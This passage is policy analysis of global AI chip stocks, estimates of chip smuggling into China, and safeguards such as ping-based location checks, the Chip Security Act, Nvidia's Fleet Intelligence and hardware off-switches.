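A reader's comment under the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The comment doesn't give the number format, and a chip does roughly half as many 16-bit calculations a second as 8-bit ones. The official figure would equal about 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit calculations, not far below the 1.8 million that Epoch AI's official and smuggled totals add up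 to, but only 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The US Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its own data on Chinese clusters are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### How many chips smugglers brought into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed estimate so far of chip smuggling into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade somewhere outside China and then reach a buyer inside it. The paper estimates the number leaving and the number arriving in two separate simulations, which should give about the same answer. Both are Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals spread.

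The diversion simulation starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations. They total about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nine-tenths of that. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the simulation discounts the cases. It counts between half and all of the largest case and possibly none of the next largest. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

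To account for undetected smuggling, the researchers assume that journalists and officials have detected about 25% of all smuggling, based on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). They expect a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The 90% interval for this rate is 10% to 80% in the main text, but a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The simulation's median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

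The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. A median of 530,000 smuggled H100e at a 25% detection rate implies that the model counts roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged diversion as real and multiplies it by four. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million smuggled at a 10% detection rate, but only about 160,000 at 80%. There is hardly any direct evidence for choosing among these rates.

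The resale simulation counts sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, a range taken from CNAS, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At middle values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 chips. The researchers think about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so dividing by 0.82 gives a rough total of 146,000. The full model also includes a few very large vendors, which pull the total up, and allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20 and Chinese demand for smuggled chips rose. Its median for the two years together is about 700,000 H100e, with a much wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

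The researchers averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion side because it rests on specific cases. The final estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, which is fair if the simulations' errors are independent. But both rely heavily on what reporters and prosecutors happened to uncover, so they could easily be wrong in the same direction, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

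The median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock and about a third of the chips in China. The second share matters for a policy aimed at China, and it ranges from about a fifth at the bottom of the interval to nearly three-fifths at the top. A safeguard that stopped all smuggling would be worth having even at the low end, but its benefit would be about three times as large at the top.

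Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in Epoch AI's largest diversion case, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 180,000 H100e. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. But it covers only one route into China, and the chips it would pay for amount to more than a quarter of the median estimate. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study by the research organisation C4ADS, also used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, and found three pathways by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users.

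### How the smuggling estimates compare

In the earliest of these estimates, made for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a 90% interval of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents for the two years together, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's median is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate.

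Part of the difference is in the number of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips and CNAS estimates 136,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000. The rest comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell line, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and ChinaTalk assumes fewer. ChinaTalk's total also contains a small error, because it counts the 140,000 chips of 2024 as 140,000 H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, each equivalent to only 0.3 H100s, so the correct figure is nearer 103,000. That would reduce ChinaTalk's two-year total to about 415,000.

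Confusing chip counts with H100 equivalents (H100e) can cause larger errors. Tavenner's interview in CSET's newsletter cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 and compares them to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000 chips, which are equivalent to 663,000 H100s. Comparing the chip count with a world total in H100e therefore understates smuggled computing power by about 30%.

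The three estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025, and Epoch AI used CNAS's range for the number of vendors. The estimates are also sensitive to news. A single indictment of people connected to the server maker Supermicro raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, and another large case could easily raise all three estimates.

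Counting smuggled chips also doesn't show how many ended up with one operator. Brokers pass the chips on to buyers in China, so the buyers, not the smugglers, hold the computing power. Reporters have found Chinese sellers who move dozens of chips a month, a vendor whose customers ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and one order of 2,000. These are tiny against a threshold of 100,000 H100e. But the two largest diversion cases each involve tens of thousands of chips, and nobody outside China knows how many of those are now in the same data centre. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, so it is unclear how well they work in a large cluster. An unknown share of the 660,000 is therefore frontier-relevant, and the rest is spread across many small purchases.

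### Lesser states and smaller firms

The figures are weakest for lesser states. It helps to separate the chips on a state's territory from those its companies own and those the government itself owns. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, mapped 137 elements of the AI supply chain and found how much the first two can differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither location nor company ownership, on its own, means that the government is in control.

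Counting by territory gives the largest total. If 72% of AI computing power is in the United States and 10% in China, about 18% is elsewhere. Applied to the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, that share is about 3.6 million. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at about 5%, or roughly 1 million. Some of these chips belong to American cloud companies, which often build data centres abroad, but no public source shows how many. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now have only a small share of the machines built for AI. It adds that location doesn't determine who uses a machine, since many can be used remotely.

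The best clue to how much computing power lesser states' own companies hold is Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category, which covers projects outside the United States that a government backs to build up its own country's capacity. Epoch AI reports that these projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100e by the end of that year and shipped almost three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, so its 2025 shipments were at most about 9.75 million. A 15% share of that is at most about 1.5 million H100e, and earlier years would add much less.

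Most of these projects belong to companies, even where a government promotes them. If companies own more than half, governments own less than about 750,000 H100e through this category, spread over many countries. A few governments might pass the 100,000 threshold, but probably only with the help of their companies. Most of these governments are American allies, such as Canada and France. None of Epoch AI's ownership categories separates Iran, North Korea or Russia from other countries, so there is no good figure for the states a government would most want a safeguard to stop.

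A government can also seize a data centre that it doesn't own, so the 3.6 million H100e on foreign soil are worth counting even though many have American owners. If a state seized an American company's chips, a licence that expired would be more useful than a location check, because everyone would already know where the chips were.

Smaller firms overlap with these categories. About a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list individually, including dozens of small cloud companies (neoclouds), businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Epoch AI thinks the neoclouds are the most important of these. Many neoclouds are American, and others run the sovereign AI projects, so some chips are counted in the totals for both smaller firms and lesser states.

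### The count by group

The table compiles these figures for the end of 2025. The first five rows add up to the world total of 20 million H100e. The fifth is what remains after subtracting the other four from that total, so any error in those four carries over into it. The last two rows overlap with earlier ones, so adding them would count some computing power twice.

| Group | Stock (H100e) | Share of world | Range | What it leaves out |
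|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% | None published for the total | Microsoft's and Meta's own chip designs |
| CoreWeave, SpaceXAI and Tesla | 1.5 million | 8% | CoreWeave: 0.81–0.87 million | Chips they rent from others |
| Chinese customers, lawful imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5–6% | Lawful imports alone: 0.40–0.57 million | Smuggled and rented chips; about 0.2 million from smaller Chinese makers |
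| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3% | 0.29–1.6 million | Anything smuggled in 2026 |
| Everyone else: smaller firms, lesser states, research bodies | 2.5 million | 12% | 1.5–2.8 million, from the smuggling range alone | Any breakdown by owner |
| *Overlapping:* sovereign AI projects, 2025 purchases | At most 1.5 million | At most 7% | Governments' own part: probably under 0.75 million | Earlier purchases; chips other than Nvidia's |
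| *Overlapping:* all chips outside the US and China | 3.6 million | 18% | None published | Who owns them |

Only the smuggling row has a proper interval for its whole total. The figures for the large American companies are probably right to within a few percentage points, because these companies and their suppliers publish accounts. For everyone else, the stock could be a million H100e higher or lower and still fit the evidence.

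Groups that safeguards are not meant to stop therefore hold most of the computing power. The owners in the top two rows have nearly 80% of it, and American courts and inspectors can already reach them. A safeguard could help mainly with the owners in the fourth and fifth rows, who together hold about 3.2 million H100e, or 16%. Part of that belongs to businesses and friendly governments that would never try to break a safeguard.

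### What has changed during 2026

These stock estimates are a year old, and the total is growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The installed total grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace held through 2026, the world would have about 50 million H100e by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million of them in the third quarter alone. That is more than the central estimates for all the chips in China, official and smuggled, at the end of 2025.

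China's share of computing power may be changing, though shares change more slowly than totals. There is no estimate yet of smuggling in 2026. Epoch AI thinks it could have risen or fallen, since Washington loosened some controls but also broke up several large smuggling operations. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so this stockpile is nearly as large as two years of smuggling.

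Lesser states may gain more than anyone. Companies and governments have announced data centres of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 4 in South Korea. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so the Emirati projects alone would equal a sixth of that. Many announced projects never get built, and American companies may own much of what is built. Even so, Europe 2031 expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to have about 11% of the world's AI computing power by the end of the decade.

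Fast growth also means old chips soon make up a small share of the world's stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 will be only about 15% of the total by the end of 2027. A safeguard built into nearly every new chip sold could therefore cover most of the world's computing power within a few years.

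## Testing location checks against smugglers and firms

Location checks are the safeguards closest to being used, and prosecutors have described enough smuggling operations to test the checks against. In most of these operations, a legitimate-looking company orders servers containing AI chips and names itself or another firm as the end user that will supposedly run them. It takes delivery in a country where it can lawfully hold the chips, often in Southeast Asia, and then ships them to China.

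### How smugglers have done it

The largest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Justice Department press release from March 2026, describes the charges against Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Liaw and Chang allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped them to its site in Taiwan and then to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False records named the buyer as the end user to satisfy Supermicro's compliance staff. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late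 April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide that servers were missing. Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers there in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That December, just before a Commerce Department inspection, a camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia.

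A smaller operation allegedly used much less elaborate deception. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries, and the FBI alleges that Lui was selling to the Chinese government. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have no obvious use for that many AI servers, though EarthMade's suppliers may never have seen who was paying. In one deal Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000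 each.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing the B300, a chip in Nvidia's Blackwell line. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

In other American cases, the supposed buyer in Tampa was a property firm that had never completed a property deal, and a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a brand that doesn't exist. The Justice Department says that ALX Solutions, a California firm founded shortly after the licence rules began, made at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments came from Hong Kong and China, and none came from the firms on the paperwork.

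Jacob Feldgoise of CSET gave Tavenner two reasons why this is so easy. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where American police can't readily step in. And a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each sale. In each of the prosecuted cases, somebody along that chain accepted a document, a label or a sticker as proof of where the chips were going. A location check is meant to replace that proof with evidence that a smuggler can't forge by printing it.

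### How a ping-based check works

The method needs a set of trusted computers at known places, usually called landmark servers, and a list of the chips with their approved sites. It then runs as follows:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends the signed number back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
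4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The last step is simple arithmetic:

greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − time the chip needs to sign) ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip takes 5 ms and signing takes almost no time, the signal travelled at most 1,000 km in total, so the chip is within 500 km of the server. A chip 2,500 km away cannot answer in under 25 ms. Erich Grunewald, who works on these checks, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

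A location check must test both the timing and the signature of a chip's reply. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the pings and pass them to the real chip in China. The signature will be genuine, but the extra distance will delay the reply. If the computer in Malaysia answers by itself, the reply will arrive on time but without the chip's signature. To pass both tests, the smuggler must extract the chip's secret key, which requires breaking the hardware's security.

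Someone cheating the check can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the chip can look further away than it is but never nearer. This suits export controls well, since a smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to look as if it were in Malaysia would need its signals to travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates the narrow problem of showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country from the general problem of finding a chip anywhere. It recommends adding the narrow check to chips as soon as possible and lists several unsolved difficulties with the general one.

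The narrow check has a wide margin in Singapore. Hainan island, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip there needs about 20 ms to answer a Singapore server through fibre. Even a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 km per ms, would need about 13 ms. A data centre just across the strait in Malaysia can answer far sooner. A verifier who accepts only replies under 13 ms would therefore exclude all of Hainan and everything beyond it, however fast the smuggler's connection.

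Hanoi is harder because it lies about 140 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to answer within about 1.4 ms to prove that it was on the Vietnamese side, or 0.9 ms if the verifier assumes the signal could travel by radio. Cables rarely run straight, and every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply adds 100 km to the radius within which it could be. The landmark server would therefore probably have to be in Hanoi too.

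The safe course is for verifiers to assume the fastest signal anybody could send, even though this gives a bigger circle. Internet traffic usually moves more slowly than light in fibre, but IAPS warns that an adversary could use dark fibre, a private line without the ordinary delays from congestion and routing. If the verifier assumes that traffic covers 100 km per ms and the smuggler's line carries it at 200, a chip 1,000 km away will appear to be 500 km away.

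Fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good worldwide coverage, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. James Petrie, who proposed the off-switch and used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't be much work.

### CSET's assessment

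CSET's September 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of pings with the alternatives. It judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise described five families of method to Tavenner, including geolocation, which comes in three types. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

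| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits the site | Qualifies, but slow and costly |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware for checking | Falls short on security |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the site on camera | The owner can stage it or, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, fake the footage with AI |
| Inventory tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's equipment | Falls short on security |
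| Geolocation: GPS | The chip reports a position from satellites | Cheap to fake, and the signal may not reach indoors |
| Geolocation: network surroundings | The system infers a position from nearby networks | Relies on public infrastructure that is insecure |
| Geolocation: pings | Trusted servers time a signed reply | Qualifies, but with "significant shortcomings" |

GPS can place an object within a few metres, but that precision doesn't help much if the owner controls the reported position. The device works out and reports its own location, and IAPS found that somebody can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS thinks GPS may be enough to check a company that is very worried about being caught, such as one that depends on its standing with regulators, but not anyone with a strong reason to cheat.

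Pings are much less precise. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish data centres in the same district. A 32 km difference changes the round-trip time by only about a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the equipment can mask it.

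CSET also found that pings can't show who is using a chip, and that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, for example by extracting its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but an exporter would need to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

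Two of CSET's recommendations concern people more than technology, and they address the weaknesses in the smuggling cases fairly well. The first is that one body should know where every chip is meant to be and report any that are elsewhere, even after several resales. At present, each reseller can truthfully say that the chips were fine when they left. The second is that a third party certified by the Commerce Department should run the servers, because a chipmaker that ran them would be policing its own customers.

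CSET would let each company choose its method during a testing period, before the department decides what to require. That seems reasonable for honest companies, but it would also let a smuggler's front company choose how it is tested during that period.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of it in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips, according to Rehman, who quotes the text. The requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already abroad that stay with their owners seem to fall outside it.

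The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques feasible on the date of enactment. The feasibility requirement favours software-only methods, and it means the department could hardly use the Act to demand the tamper-resistant location hardware that Ansari rates as still needing research.

Newsroom America lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals, in which a chip would report its location when it comes online. A company attestation appears to be a firm's own assurance rather than a signature from the chip. If so, the options differ greatly in strength. Supermicro's buyer in Southeast Asia gave assurances for two years and backed them with forged records, and a front company could meet an attestation rule the same way. How much the Act achieves therefore depends mostly on which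 option the department chooses.

The Act would produce reports but would not lock any chips. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, the CAIS Action Fund, says that the text "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the passage it quotes only says that nobody may read the Act as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That passage would not stop Nvidia from adding such a mechanism, or another law from requiring one. Representative Foster plans to introduce such a law in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

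According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), the Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December. Congress almost always passes the defence bill, so the Act's prospects looked good in early December, though the final text was not yet out. If the Act becomes law that month and the department uses the whole year, the requirement will begin around the end of 2027.

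### What Nvidia already requires

Nvidia has moved sooner for some customers, saying on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. The software dates from 2025 and now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It began as a way for customers to see all their chips, watch for faults and confirm that nobody has tampered with them. It also uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are in authorised places, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Customers can then show the result to Commerce Department auditors. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

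Fleet Intelligence is partly an inventory tool, a type of check that CSET found insecure, and partly a ping check. Nvidia hasn't published the details that would show which it resembles more, such as who runs the landmark servers and how much the result relies on data from the customer's own machines. Nvidia also hasn't said when the rule starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

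Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as Fleet Intelligence now monitors. The monitored chips so far mostly belong to customers who chose to join, and those customers are unlikely to be smuggling chips into China.

Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports that work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin line, according to Voltgrid News, which cites Tech Times. The H100 can sign a statement of its identity, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on it, so the limit may lie in Nvidia's software rather than the chip. Until Nvidia removes that limit, the system does not cover the H100 or H200. Nearly all the servers EarthMade bought in 2023 and 2024 would have been too old, but the 130 servers in the Keelung case were new enough.

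The rule would also miss many of the buyers in the prosecuted cases because it applies to cloud companies. EarthMade and ALX Solutions were American resellers, and their named customers were often freight firms. The buyer in Southeast Asia bought from Supermicro, a server maker, rather than from Nvidia, so the rule would have covered it only if Nvidia had required Supermicro to pass the condition on to its customers.

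The rule could still be useful where Nvidia can't enforce it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for chips. If most honest buyers come to agree, a buyer who refuses will stand out. Rudometkin also worries that honest customers in Malaysia, who have already passed background checks, now face another layer of compliance.

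### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "new", "untested" and "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection of private conversations.

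AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia has acknowledged it could build a system to transmit limited data on a chip's location. Since 30 November, Nvidia has been telling foreign cloud companies that they must install one. Given that requirement, the basic location check no longer looks infeasible on recent chips.

Nobody has published a trial in which a determined team tried to fool a ping-based location system running on thousands of chips. IAPS expects that pings combined with a central register of chips would make cheating at scale impractical for most adversaries other than states. This is plausible because the smugglers in the court cases used simple tools such as hair dryers, not lab equipment such as microscopes. But they used simple tools because those were enough, and they would presumably try harder against a better check. The court cases don't show how much more they could do.

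### How failure would show

Most of the cheaper ways for a smuggler to get past the ping leave it working as designed. The table shows what a regulator would see in each situation from a ping and from a surprise inspection in which the inspector switches servers on.

| Situation | Ping | Surprise inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China, offline | No reply | Finds dummies or an empty room |
| Chips in China, online | Reply arrives too late | Finds dummies or an empty room |
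| Chips still in crates at the approved site | No reply | Clears the buyer |
| Chips in another data centre a few miles away | Passes | Finds them missing |
| Chips at the approved site, rented to a forbidden customer | Passes | Passes, unless the inspector examines customer records |
| Chips at the approved site of a company with a hidden Chinese owner | Passes | Passes, unless the inspector traces the owner |

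A dummy server has no key and can't sign anything, so the dummy servers that Supermicro's buyer used could not have passed a ping check. But the buyer could have said that the servers were in storage, where they supposedly were, and a real server in a crate doesn't reply either. Avellar and Grunewald accept that pings show little during shipping and warehousing. They propose using pings as a first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

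A chip's failure to reply to a location check is weaker evidence of smuggling when many legally held chips also fail to reply. Suppose a million chips have been exported, smugglers have taken 2% of them, and 5% of the rest are off for repair, in storage or on closed networks. If none of the smuggled chips reply, 20,000 smuggled chips and 49,000 legally held ones will be silent. An inspector who picks a silent chip at random then has a 29% chance of finding a smuggled one, compared with 2% when picking from all the exported chips. About seven in ten inspection trips would still lead to a chip that was not smuggled.

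Grouping chips by buyer makes diversion easier to detect. IAPS expects regulators to monitor chips in groups, such as those that one customer bought or one shipping company carried. At the same 5% rate, an honest buyer of 2,000 chips would have about 100 silent ones, while a front company that had shipped them all to China would have 2,000. Even in the Keelung case, where 74 of 130 servers were allegedly diverted, 57% would have been silent. The method works less well on a large company that diverts a small share of its chips. The overseas cloud company with 20,000 chips could divert 1,000 of them, gaining $20 million at $20,000 each, and its silent share would rise only to about 10%, which it could blame on temporary problems.

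Location checks also need a deadline for chips to respond. If a chip must respond within 60 days of delivery and the seller stops further orders until it does, a front company gets away with one round of purchases, but that round can be large. At the pace prosecutors describe for the spring of 2025, Supermicro's buyer could have moved more than $1 billion of servers in 60 days. Limiting orders from customers whose earlier chips haven't yet responded would do more than the location check alone.

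If new customers could buy no more than 25 servers before their first location check, smugglers would respond by using more front companies. At EarthMade's price of about $281,000 a server, $2.5 billion buys roughly 8,900 servers, and moving that many would take about 350 companies. Registering each one would cost a few thousand dollars, a tiny part of the profit. The hard part would be giving each a believable business, a bank account and a warehouse without reusing the same people. Location checks make smuggling harder mainly through the risk that one exposed company leads investigators to the others.

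A location check can't catch a company that keeps its chips where it said it would and lies only about who owns it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (November 2026) found that at least two Nvidia customers in California had Chinese owners. Their chips could all answer a ping from California correctly and on time. Kondi traces the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. Finding such owners takes corporate records. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters search these records before a sale, because the search can't monitor a buyer afterwards.

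Rehman points out that the Act's option for on-site audits calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random. A company that knows the date can move things before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice. The Supermicro case supports this directly, since the stickers went onto the dummies the night before the inspection.

Short notice alone would not have exposed the replicas in August, because Supermicro's own team counted them and was satisfied. Inspectors also need to choose some servers at random themselves, plug them in and have the chips sign a fresh number. If dummies had replaced 74 of the 130 Keelung servers, testing five would find at least one dummy about 99% of the time. If only one server in ten were a dummy, inspectors would have to test about 22 to have a 90% chance of finding one. In either case, they could finish in an afternoon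 and would need only a power cable.

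## Working out what a break costs and who can use it

A smuggler whose chips fail a location check still has working chips to sell. A safeguard that locks the chip hurts the trade more, because the buyer can't use the chip until somebody defeats the lock. Smuggling then depends on how much it costs to defeat the lock and how many people can do it once one laboratory has found a way. The two main designs for such a lock, the off-switch and the FlexHEG, have different weak points.

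### Thousands of locks on one chip

Nobody can reliably send a "stop" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. The chip in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* therefore stops by itself unless permission keeps arriving. Each of its thousands of security blocks goes through the same steps:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use.
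2. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The signed number is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up.

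Each block does a small piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip gives wrong answers if its blocks stop. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual odds in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once. Here the attacker must get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

Old licences don't help an attacker, because each one is valid for only one random number. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block every day for five years. Authorisers would have issued about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new random number matched an old one would be about 1 in 10 trillion trillion.

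However, if a flaw in their common design makes one block accept a forged licence, the other 9,999 will accept it too. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, with different signature methods. Some would use no cryptography. A block of that kind shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 bits that the block picks at random. After five years about half of the bits would be public, but an attacker would still need about 33 million guesses to fake a licence. With a one-second delay on each guess, faking one month's licence would take about a year.

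### A guard sealed in with the chip

The FlexHEG puts its defences in one place, the enclosure that holds the AI chip and its guarantee processor. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, the processor's rules are programmable and could, for example, require an unexpired licence or forbid training runs above a certain size.

When sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, the system wipes the secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The sensors and their response work separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

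O'Gara and colleagues use the term "tamper-respondent" for protection that reacts in this way. How strongly it should react depends on its purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats tamper evidence as enough for checking what a chip has already done. Enforcing a promise about future use takes more, because an owner who doesn't mind being caught could open the enclosure, disconnect the guard and carry on. The paper therefore calls for an enclosure that can disable the chip before anyone can disconnect the guard. Export controls need this stronger version, since a smuggler's customer won't mind a broken seal.

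Enclosures also have problems with power and heat. Their sensors need power, and a chip in a crate has none unless the enclosure includes a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deriving the chip's key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so that cutting into it destroys the key even with the power off. Much of the existing research concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to release that heat without giving an attacker a way in.

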